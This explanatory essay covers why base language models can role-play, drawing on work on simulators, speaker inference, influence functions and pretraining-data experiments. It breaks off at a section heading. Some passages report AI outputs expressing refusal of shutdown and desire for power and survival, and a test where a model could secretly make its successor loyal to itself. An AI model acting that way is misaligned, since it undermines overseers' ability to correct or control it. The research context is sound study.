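# Why language models can play characters without being trained to role-play

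## What it means for a language model to play a role

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on books, web pages, scripts and forum threads, without exercises in playing a role. It can still continue a speech in the style of a named politician, or answer a question as a detective from a novel would. Role-play here means producing text as a given speaker would, including in situations that don't appear in the training text. The speaker is the person or character whose words come next, who may be a document's author, someone quoted in it, or a fictional character.

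*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) uses a prompt laid out like a play to explain why early chat programs had a script hidden inside them. In the prompt, Fred asks what country is south of Rwanda, and the next line contains only Jane's name and a colon. A question followed directly by its answer is fairly unlikely in ordinary prose. But the public corpus contains plenty of plays and film scripts, where one character's question usually gets another character's answer, so the likely words after "Jane:" are the ones that name Burundi.

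Jane's answer to Fred is produced one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the prompt, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "Burundi" 0.6, "It" 0.2 and "I" 0.1 (these numbers are invented). A separate, simple program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The longer text then goes back into the model, which returns new probabilities, and the program draws again. If the first draw is "I", then "think" becomes a likely next token, and Jane sounds slightly hesitant. When her line is over, the most likely continuation is Fred's name and another colon, because that is how scripts continue. The model will write Fred's part too, unless the surrounding software stops it to give a human user the turn.

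Nobody programmed a character called Jane into the model. If a different name comes before the colon in a line of dialogue, the model's probabilities for the next words change, often in ways that suit the name. An account of role-play has to explain this change.

### Training by prediction

Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model is, strictly speaking, only the function p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. The chat window and the loop that draws tokens from these probabilities are extra software.

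Training on next-token prediction produces this function. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), illustrates it with the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises: given "The", predict "answer"; given "The answer", predict "is"; and so on. After each exercise, the training program computes a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the penalty.

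Log loss heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the text so far leaves two continuations equally likely, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving each a probability of one half. When the text doesn't show whether an enthusiast or a crank is speaking, the model does best by dividing probability between what each would write, and it can stop dividing it once the text shows which one is speaking.

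As janus stresses, the model trains only on existing text during this stage, and nobody samples its output or rewards it for performing well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this stage pre-training and a model that has had no other training a base model, which are now the standard names. Post-training then adjusts the base model with demonstrations, preferences or rewards until it replies as a helpful assistant would. Role-play by a base model is especially informative because it can't be the result of training it to play characters.

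### How the idea developed

People noticed that language models could play characters well before they had a theory of it. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it without fine-tuning, mostly on tasks such as translation, arithmetic and quiz questions. Users with early access asked it to imitate particular people and characters. Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*, asked for a Harry Potter screenplay in the style of Raymond Chandler and got Harry in a ratty tweed suit, brooding over a photograph of a blonde. Given a headline about Kanye West running for president and an opening question from the interviewer Anderson Cooper, the model wrote an interview in which West promises "to make everything awesome again". Sabeti reported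 that he picked the best of a few tries in about two thirds of the examples, so they show what GPT-3 could produce but not how often it did.

That July, *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, collected short pieces by philosophers about the model. David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave the example of a prompt that starts with a character. If the character is Sarah, who likes science, the model continues as Sarah and praises science, but if the character is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it continues as Bob and criticizes science. Askell's explanation was that many different people had written the training data, so the model had no single identity or set of beliefs that stayed the same across prompts.

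Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that predicting how a human-written passage continues would require modeling the writer's intentions. They also said that the model's probabilities cover all the ways any person might continue the text, which is why a vague prompt gets such varied results. They recommended naming a character to get a certain kind of answer, for example by addressing a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand.

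Reynolds and McDonell (2021) came close to measuring the effect of giving a model a role. For French-to-English translation, one of their prompts described a masterful translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase", and another had only the labels "French" and "English", each followed by a colon. They compared both with their own rerun of OpenAI's original prompt, all without worked examples. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

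| Prompt | Smaller GPT-3 model | Larger GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, rerun | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Labels and colons | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the prompt's layout. The expert translator persona added three points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one. This is only one task, and a good translator is not much of a character, but the result suggests that gains credited to a persona may come from formatting as simple as a pair of colons.

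*Simulators*, which janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, introduced much of the vocabulary used in this discussion. Writers on AI safety had long sorted imagined AI systems into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out orders. janus argued that GPT fitted none of these categories and called it a simulator, and the characters in its text "simulacra". janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a person sitting an exam even though any wrong answers are the person's. In the same way, a character in generated text can have a goal that the network producing the text does not have. janus also rejected the idea of a hidden actor who wants to play parts well, arguing that there was no evidence for this extra assumption.

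The most testable version came that December in *Language Models as Agent Models*, by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. Andreas (2022) claims that, while predicting the next word, current models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations causally affect what the model writes next, as a person's state of mind affects what the person says. "Infer" here means that the network computes something from the text that tracks a fact about the speaker, which doesn't require inner deliberation.

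In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt describes Pat as someone who has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat predicts the ball will land first, and then explains why this is wrong. The model describes the same physics in both cases but gives Pat a different belief. Andreas does not call such models human-like in general, and he opens his paper with a sample of model output that contradicts itself about whether the narrator ate grilled cheese before her mother died.

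Pat is imperfect evidence about pre-training because the samples came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained further to follow instructions. Marks and colleagues give a cleaner example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and it had David give her a lukewarm reference. They think this requires modelling what Linda and David each believe and want. That may be right, but rivals who give faint praise are also common in office fiction, so the model may have reproduced a familiar plot.

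Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought the idea to a wider scientific audience in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Chat programs then began with a hidden preamble describing an assistant, followed by sample dialogue. The model's task is to continue text plausibly, so it continues as the character described. The user's messages add to that description and can change the character. Shanahan et al. recommend describing this as role-play so that ordinary words like "believes" can apply to the character without applying to the machine. They also say that a model keeps many possible characters open at once, but they take no position on whether the network explicitly represents any of them. Their account therefore claims less than Andreas's, and it would still hold if someone proved that the network contains nothing resembling a speaker.

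Researchers now build on Andreas's version. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, adopt it outright and treat a base model as a mixture of possible human speakers. Marks and colleagues extend it to the trained assistant, which they treat as one more character. Others are more cautious. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. They observe that this constancy can make the speaker's text easier to predict, but they describe as a hypothesis the idea that models therefore learn to simulate personas. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, write that the way a model internally represents who is speaking "remains underexplored".

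### Three claims to test

The explanation runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Knowing who is speaking makes the next token easier to predict.
2. Trained models do infer the speaker from the text so far.
3. That inference produces the role-play.

A researcher could in principle measure how much knowing the speaker helps prediction without looking inside any network. The test is to tell a predictor who the author is and see how far the log loss falls. The speaker is a latent variable, the statistical term for a fact that shaped the text but is not written in it. Some latent variables improve prediction a lot and others hardly at all. If knowing the author improved it only slightly, a model might never learn to infer the author during training, because it would still have so much grammar and general knowledge to learn.

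To test whether a language model infers who is speaking, researchers examine what the network computes. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If the probe can identify which of two authors wrote a passage that was not in its training data, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers check whether it does by steering the model, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text and observing whether the text changes as expected.

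Andreas describes an experiment from before GPT-3 in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained an older type of network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The value of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When they held that neuron at its maximum or minimum, the network wrote glowing or hostile reviews accordingly. Training on prediction alone had produced an internal variable that represented the reviewer's attitude and controlled the writing. An attitude to a product is much simpler than a whole person. Andreas gets a similar pair of results for author identity, but in a toy network trained on an invented encyclopedia.

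### Two simpler explanations

One alternative is that the model copies, stitching together pieces of the many scripts and speeches it has seen, without anything that corresponds to a speaker. Marks and colleagues describe a common opinion like this, that AI assistants "narrowly pattern-match user inputs to training data". Copying does explain part of what looks like role-play. *Simulators*, by janus, reprints imitation Shakespeare that a small network from 2015 generated one text character at a time. It has named speakers taking turns, a clown who says "sir", and a duke who remarks that "your wit is in the care of side and that". The form of a play is evidently easy to learn, so a page laid out as dialogue is no evidence that anything in the model corresponds to the speakers.

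If a model only copied its training text, its role-play should break down in situations the text never covered. It is harder to rule out that the model recombines fragments of that text. In 2020, Askell wondered whether GPT-3 was generalising or just combining things it had already seen, and she had begun to doubt that the two are easy to separate. Separating them is even harder when the character is famous. *Beyond Math* (2024) gave models a dialogue and asked who was speaking. One prompt told them to rely on direct recall of the text, and another told them to work from relationships, events and personality traits. A model can name the right speaker either way, and one told to recall may infer anyway, so neither the answer nor the prompt shows which method it used.

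The other alternative is that the model is making general use of context. Large language models are good at continuing whatever pattern they find in a prompt, which Brown and colleagues call in-context learning. In one of their tests, which involved no speaker, GPT-3 had to remove random symbols from words after seeing a few solved examples. Larger models made better use of the examples. The model may treat Sarah's prompt the same way, continuing a text that is friendly to science in the same spirit. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that this ability to continue a pattern underpins much of their account. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training, and it is also unclear which of these happens with a new character.

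Saying that a model only predicts the next token describes its task but not its method, so it doesn't settle whether the model infers a speaker. Shanahan wrote in 2022 that many intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, but has since regretted the phrase and would now say "cast as". Inferring a speaker is one way of using context, so the dispute is over whether the network has anything specific to speakers. Askell's prompts can't decide this, because each contains the opinion that the model goes on to repeat. Asking Sarah and Bob about something neither prompt mentions would be a better test, although word associations with "science" might still produce the answer on a somewhat distant topic. Word associations would have more trouble explaining a direction in the network's activations that tracks the speaker across unrelated topics and changes the voice when an experimenter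 adjusts it.

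## Speech and descriptions of speakers in the training text

A base model's training text includes a lot of dialogue that novelists and screenwriters wrote for their characters. It also includes interviews and forum threads, in which real people answer each other under their own names, and probably logs of role-playing games whose players typed in character. So "without being trained to role-play" can only mean that nobody selected this material as practice or rewarded the model for staying in character. Because the training text contains plenty of role-play, copying is a serious explanation for the model's ability to play characters.

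Datasets made for role-play pair a named character with the replies the developers want, in roughly the layout the finished model will use. For Character-LLM (2023), a language model wrote scenes from the lives of figures such as Beethoven and Cleopatra, and the developers fine-tuned a separate model on each figure's scenes. RoleLLM's dataset, from the same year, contains questions with answers in the voices of 100 characters. In a novel, by contrast, a detective's lines are spread over three hundred pages, among descriptions of weather and furniture that the model also has to predict.

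The most direct test of how much the fiction and dialogue matter would be to remove them from a corpus, train a model on the rest, and ask it to play a character. Dialogue would be hard to separate from other text, because news reports, court records and history books also quote people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower removal experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They removed text about AI, trained a model from scratch, and measured how it predicted an AI assistant would behave.

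Their experiment also involves a distinction between text that contains a speaker's words and text that describes the speaker. A model trained on a lot of Sherlock Holmes's dialogue could produce more of it by continuing similar text. If its training text only describes Holmes, for example in an encyclopedia entry that calls him arrogant, the model has to turn that fact into a way of talking, and the arrogant sentence it writes will look nothing like the entry. Role-play learned from descriptions is therefore harder to explain as copying.

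### Tracing replies back to training passages

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training passages that most increased the probability of a particular reply. They used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates from the finished model how that probability would change if a passage were added to the corpus and the model were trained again. Retraining the model for each of millions of passages would take too much computation.

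The estimate starts with the gradient of the loss on a training passage z, written ∇L(z). The gradient shows how the loss on that passage responds to a small change in each parameter, and so which way another copy of the passage would push the parameters. The rest of the corpus resists some of these changes more than others, because the model still has to predict everything else. A matrix H, which describes the curvature of the total loss, captures that resistance. The last step is to ask whether the resulting change in parameters would raise f, the log-probability of the reply under study:

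influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by e, or about 2.7. With an influence of 0.1, one more copy would raise the probability by about 11%. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to compute for a language model, and much of the paper is about an approximation that takes much less computation.

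Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four pre-trained models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For most of their analyses, they scanned at least 10 million 512-token passages. Many of the replies they studied came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant, which was larger than any of the four and had already gone through post-training. Their results therefore concern which texts make a base model able to produce such a reply. They can't explain why the assistant gave that reply rather than another.

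In three of the replies, the assistant talked like a dangerous or frightened AI. The table gives an example of a highly influential passage for each reply, in the smallest and the largest model.

| What the assistant said | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't consent to being shut down and wants to go on living and learning | A history of Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had got used to existing under their own authority | A science fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why his human colleagues must leave him |
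| Its plan for making paperclips includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production | The word "paper" over and over | An article about machines that might hide their abilities to protect themselves |
| Its goals are to gain resources and power and to survive | A page about Minecraft servers, where players gather resources and fight off hostile players | An essay on a robot that disables its own off switch so that it can fetch the coffee |

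The small model's passages share words with the reply and little else, while the large model's share a theme. For the shutdown reply, the large model's passages were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things, but the second most influential was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. A separate search of passages that shared words with the reply found a piece about chronic illness in which the writer's Body, Brain and Bowels argue in labelled turns. Both passages are about struggling to carry on, and neither mentions AI.

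The same pattern appeared with a comic reply. A user claimed to have a rare condition that made true statements read as false, and asked for false answers. The assistant replied that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and had made Nickelback the official government band. In the small model, the most influential passages mostly shared names and phrases with the reply, such as "Nickelback". In the largest model, the top 50 included passages that resembled the reply in genre and tone. These were political satire, fake news and parodies, including a mock report about customs posts between villages on a Scottish island.

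These results include both kinds of source. For the shutdown reply, the model drew on scenes in which characters speak and act. For the paperclip plan and the list of goals, the influential passages in the largest model were almost entirely articles about the risks of powerful AI, which describe how such a machine would behave but contain no dialogue from it.

Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences in the training text they searched. They would probably have noticed any, because searching for shared words favours copies. When they tested the method on replies that were certainly memorised, including part of the Gettysburg Address, the top passages contained the exact text. No single passage accounted for a reply. In the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 for the eight replies and completions whose influence scores they plotted.

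This is good evidence against crude copying, in which the model reproduces a speech from its corpus. It is also evidence against stitching together short phrases, at least for the largest model, because the influential passages shared so little wording with the reply. But it gives limited support to the idea that the model works out a character's goals and then reasons about how to achieve them. If the model did that, Grosse and colleagues would have expected passages with complex plans to rank highly, and they saw none. They concluded that the model was imitating, at a high level of abstraction, how certain kinds of agent behave. They called the absence of passages with complex plans only weak evidence against more sophisticated representations of agents, since an ability to plan might come from so many passages that none would stand out.

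The method would also miss abilities that form through large reorganisations of the network during training, because it approximates the effect of a tiny change to the finished model. It covered only some of the network's parameters. The researchers searched only a fraction of the corpus and thought they had probably missed passages more influential than the ones they reported.

### Learning a character from descriptions alone

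Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can act on a description without examples of the behaviour. They invented seven chatbots with animal names and gave each a simple habit. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned base models on statements about these chatbots, with no samples of their responses, and then asked how each chatbot would respond to a question. The prompt named the chatbot but not its habit.

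Berglund and colleagues first trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of a single description of each chatbot, for up to five passes through the data. It scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, against 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. It reached 37% when they also included demonstrations by three other chatbots that were not part of the test. With the same data and prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 10%.

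The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the scores with paraphrases and demonstrations, for the largest GPT-3 model and for LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta:

| What the descriptions said the chatbot does | Largest GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to everything | 100% | 76% |
| Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 51% |
| Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
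| Gives the sentiment of the input | 10% | 15% |
| Picks out the name in the input | 10% | 2% |
| Answers in German | 0% | 9% |
| Answers incorrectly | 0% | 1% |

The perfect score is the least impressive, because the description contains the words of the reply and the model only had to repeat them. The antonyms and calling codes are much better evidence against copying, because the model had to recall what the named chatbot does and then do it for a word or country that the description didn't mention.

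Pangolin's German is the paper's example of the idea, but it hardly worked in this test. In a harder version, one set of documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompts mentioned only Latent's assistant. Most combinations of model and prompt scored close to zero, but GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time when the prompt was laid out like a script, with the assistant's name before a colon. This layout may have made the next words look more like something Pangolin would say than something a writer would say about Pangolin, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

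German also appeared after reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Berglund and colleagues asked Pangolin, in English, for film reviews, and awarded up to one point for positive sentiment and ten more for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a LLaMA-7B model previously trained on the descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A comparison model, trained on the same data without those descriptions, never learned to answer in German. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces occasionally, so the descriptions must have made the model more likely to answer in German as Pangolin, even though it rarely did so in ordinary testing.

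Paraphrases may have mattered so much partly because they vary the order of the information, while three hundred copies of one sentence all keep the same order. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage naming the first president of an invented republic had much less influence if the president's name came before the office and the prompt gave the office first. Berglund and colleagues noticed something similar when they trained models on facts about invented people. Nobody tested whether word order mattered for the chatbots, though, and paraphrases differ in many other ways. Real corpora usually state a well-known fact in many different wordings, so the paraphrased version is more realistic.

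Given enough data, even the smallest models could correctly answer questions in unfamiliar wording about what each chatbot did, but they seldom behaved that way themselves. A model may therefore be able to describe a character in detail and still play it badly.

Real text also contains conflicting descriptions of people. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting accounts of 60 chatbots, and demonstrations for 40 of them showed which outlet was usually right. For the other 20, the model repeated the more reliable outlet's account at least 92% of the time when that outlet was right in at least three quarters of cases. The model only had to state the chatbots' behaviour, not act it out, but it had learned to take into account which outlet was making the claim.

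These results are evidence against both copying and ordinary use of context, because the prompt didn't contain the description. The model must have stored it during training and retrieved it when the chatbot's name came up. But the models already knew German, antonyms and calling codes from pre-training, and a single habit is much simpler than a personality. The researchers also used fine-tuning as a substitute for pre-training, which takes more compute. Performance fell only modestly when they mixed ordinary web text into the chatbot data, up to 80% of the total, which suggests that the effect doesn't require training data that is mostly about the chatbots.

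### Changing the text before training

Tice and colleagues studied the same question in pre-training, using the AI assistant, a character that the corpus describes at length. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used lists of terms to flag text about AI in general and about sinister artificial beings such as HAL 9000, then replaced the flagged text, which made up 9.3% of the main pre-training data. For others, they kept all the original data and added synthetic documents in which AIs face a high-stakes decision and choose well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and plot summaries.

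The researchers told each model that it was an AI and gave it two actions to choose between. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model preferred the bad option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook-based questions.

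| Pre-training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| The same kind of documents added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| The same kind of documents added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

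What people write about AI clearly affects what a base model predicts an AI will do. The textbook questions are the better evidence that the model wasn't copying, because no added document described what an AI had done in those situations. Adding only about 500 million tokens of synthetic text late in training moved the answers a long way in both directions. But when Tice and colleagues spread documents about badly behaved AI throughout training, the effect was small and didn't carry over to the textbook questions, and they have no clear explanation for that.

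The model trained on little text about AI chose the bad option less often, but this may have been because it had not learned a clear version of the character. Its answers to questionnaires about general personality traits stayed closer to chance than those of the other models. It also scored worse than the unfiltered model on unpleasant traits such as narcissism, and Tice and colleagues suggest that it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. If so, removing the text about a character leaves the model with a vaguer character, as one would expect if the character comes from that text.

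Surprisingly, adding fiction to the training text improved the model's answers far less than adding the synthetic documents did. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories. One consisted of public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. In the other, a set of 28,872 stories, the virtuous figure was an entity with an invented name. The researchers point out that stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that these ones rarely involved the kind of decision in the test. When told it was the invented entity, the model trained on the second set chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered model. But the AI material had been removed from its training text, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may account for little of the difference.

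These results do not show that novels prepare models poorly for role-play. The test only required the model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, as one character. A model could do well by learning that AIs pick the responsible-sounding option, which takes more than copying a scene but much less than speaking as a character. The researchers could also afford only one training run per condition.

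Minder and colleagues added speech instead of descriptions. They had a language model read the beginning of a web document and a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and the use of power, then write a short first-person comment that cited the relevant articles by number. They inserted the comment at a random point in the document, after a special marker. They added comments to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus, but the comments averaged only 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The experiment can show whether predicting one speaker's scattered remarks is enough to produce a character that behaves consistently elsewhere, but not what a model learns from an ordinary corpus, because the comments were written to create a persona.

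The researchers tested their models only after post-training on 300,000 conversations, with replies in the same reflective style. In moral dilemmas for an AI, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than a model never trained on them. With 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text, the difference was about 2 points. Including the comments only in the last phase of pre-training didn't help with these dilemmas. Including them from the start didn't help either if the post-training replies were in an ordinary style, which suggests that the model had learned the speaker's values as part of a particular voice.

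Minder and colleagues also tried third-person comments in the smaller models. Models trained on these were hardly better than the plain one at choosing actions that fit the constitution, while first-person comments clearly helped. This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' success with descriptions. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents were about AIs facing the kinds of decisions in the test, whereas a third-person comment on a web page doesn't obviously describe how anyone in particular would act. The two groups used different tests and model sizes, so the comparison can't settle whether speech or description teaches a character better.

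In another experiment, which bears more directly on copying, Minder and colleagues chose five articles of the constitution and, for each one, removed every post-training conversation that cited it. They then tested the model on questions relevant to that article. The model pre-trained with the comments still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, averaged over the five. The plain model never cited it, since nothing in its training had shown that the article existed. The citations had appeared in the first model's training data only in remarks on web documents, but the model used them in answers to users. Numbered citations are easy to copy, but their use in this new setting shows that whatever the model had learned about the speaker partly carried over.

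## Why knowing the speaker makes the next word easier to predict

Ordinary web pages seldom show whose words come next as clearly as Minder and colleagues' marked comments did, and many don't name their author at all. A model can still lower its log loss by inferring who is writing. The size of the reduction depends on how much the writers differ and how much text the model has already read. A collection with only two writers is enough to show both effects.

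Suppose A and B each wrote half of the documents. Each document is unsigned, has one author, and contains only affirmative answers to a series of questions. A writes "aye" 90% of the time, B writes it 10% of the time, and both otherwise write "yes". Neither writer's choice depends on their earlier answers.

Losses here are in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, so a word predicted with probability 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. "Aye" and "yes" are equally common in the collection. A model that ignores the author can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit per answer however long the document is. A model that is given A as the author can give "aye" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits the tenth time, an average of 0.47. A model that isn't given the author but uses the earlier answers has an average loss between 0.47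 and 1 bit.

### The best possible prediction

Write p for the true frequencies with which each word follows a given text, and q for the model's probabilities. The model's expected loss on the next word is

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true frequencies, so no model can reduce it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. For example, on the first answer of a document, a model that gives "aye" a probability of 0.9, as though the author were certainly A, has an average loss of 1.74 bits instead of 1.

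So the best predictor matches the true frequencies, and those frequencies come from different speakers. With S for the speaker, the ordinary rules of probability give

p(next | text) = Σ_S p(next | text, S) · p(S | text)

The sum runs over everyone who might be speaking. p(next | text, S) is the probability that speaker S would continue this text with that word. It depends on grammar and topic as well as the speaker's habits. p(S | text) is the posterior, the probability that S is the speaker given the text so far. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying the prior p(S), the share of documents S wrote, by the probability that S would have written this text, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 across all speakers.

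Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derived this mixture as the predictor with the lowest expected log loss when a hidden source generates each sequence. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state a version as a theorem and point out that it holds for any architecture. The architecture doesn't matter because the formula describes the text, not the network, so any predictor, even an impossibly large lookup table, matches it if it gets the frequencies right.

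### The two writers, answer by answer

Before the first answer, A and B are equally likely to be the speaker. A answers "aye" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so if the first answer is "aye", the probability that the speaker is A rises to 0.9. The probability that the next answer is also "aye" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Answers so far | Posterior for A | Probability that the next answer is "aye" | Expected loss on it, in bits |
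|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| aye | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| aye, aye | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| aye, yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| aye, aye, aye | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

If the first answer is "yes", the losses are the same, with B in place of A. The first two answers match 82% of the time, and the loss on the third is then 0.50 bits. The other 18% of the time, the first two answers differ and cancel out, so the loss on the third is a full bit again. The average loss on the third answer is 0.59 bits.

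| Answer | Author ignored | Author inferred | Author told | Saved by being told instead of inferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 4th | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The last column is the conditional mutual information between the speaker and the next word, given the text so far:

I(S; next | text) = H(next | text) − H(next | text, S)

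Each H is an average over texts and equals the expected loss of the best predictor with that information. The difference can't be negative, so knowing the speaker never increases the loss on average, though it can in a particular case. When A happens to open with "yes", the loss is 3.32 bits for the model that knows the author and only 1 bit for the one that doesn't.

### What follows from the formula

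Training doesn't require author labels, because a model that infers the author gets a lower penalty anyway. Ortega and colleagues argue that hiding the source forces a model to use the earlier part of a sequence to improve its predictions.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 related artificial grammars and trained some models with labels identifying the grammar on half of the sequences. The labels lowered the loss only when they were also present at test time. Without them, models trained on full labels never grammatically completed a sequence from its first five tokens, while models that had never seen a label did so 81% of the time. Given 25 tokens, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Training with labels seems to have given the models less practice at inferring the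 grammar from a few tokens.

A name helps most at the start of a text, before the writing has revealed its author. In the two-writer example, being told the author rather than inferring it reduces the total prediction loss by at most 1 bit over an entire document, because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about the author to begin with. Ortega and colleagues give the general bound, which is minus the logarithm of the speaker's prior probability. For a speaker who wrote one document in a million, that is about 20 bits, however long the document. Ignoring the author adds 0.53 bits of loss with every answer. Over 100 answers, the total loss is 100 bits for a model that ignores the author, less than 48 for one that infers the author, and 47 for one that knows the author. In a long document, a model that can infer the author therefore gets most of the benefit even without a name.

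Identifying the speaker takes more text when there are many possible speakers who differ only slightly. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove for a simplified transformer that uncertainty about which type of task a prompt contains vanishes exponentially fast, after only a few examples. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, studied sequences of flips of a coin that could have any bias. There the excess loss is inversely proportional to the number of flips, so halving it takes twice as many. Real authors are probably more like the coins than the task types, since their styles differ by degrees.

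The formula also explains how a model can play one character consistently when nobody has chosen a character for it. When a program samples a document from the best predictor, the first answer is "aye" or "yes" with equal probability. If it is "aye", the next is "aye" with probability 0.82, and the document soon settles into A's habits. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same distribution over whole documents as choosing an author at random and letting that author write. In ten sampled answers, at least eight will be the same word 93% of the time, compared with only 11% if the model ignored the author. The 0.5 at the start reflects uncertainty about which of the two authors is writing, not a third author who uses both words equally.

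In an example from Andreas, a model is continuing a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property, and the sampling program happens to draw the unlikely word "sentient". A plausible continuation then has to reflect what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would think, even though hardly anyone in the training text believes in them. The sampled word has changed the model's posterior over authors. A name or description in the prompt changes it in the same way, except that a user has supplied the evidence.

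### The same formula for tasks

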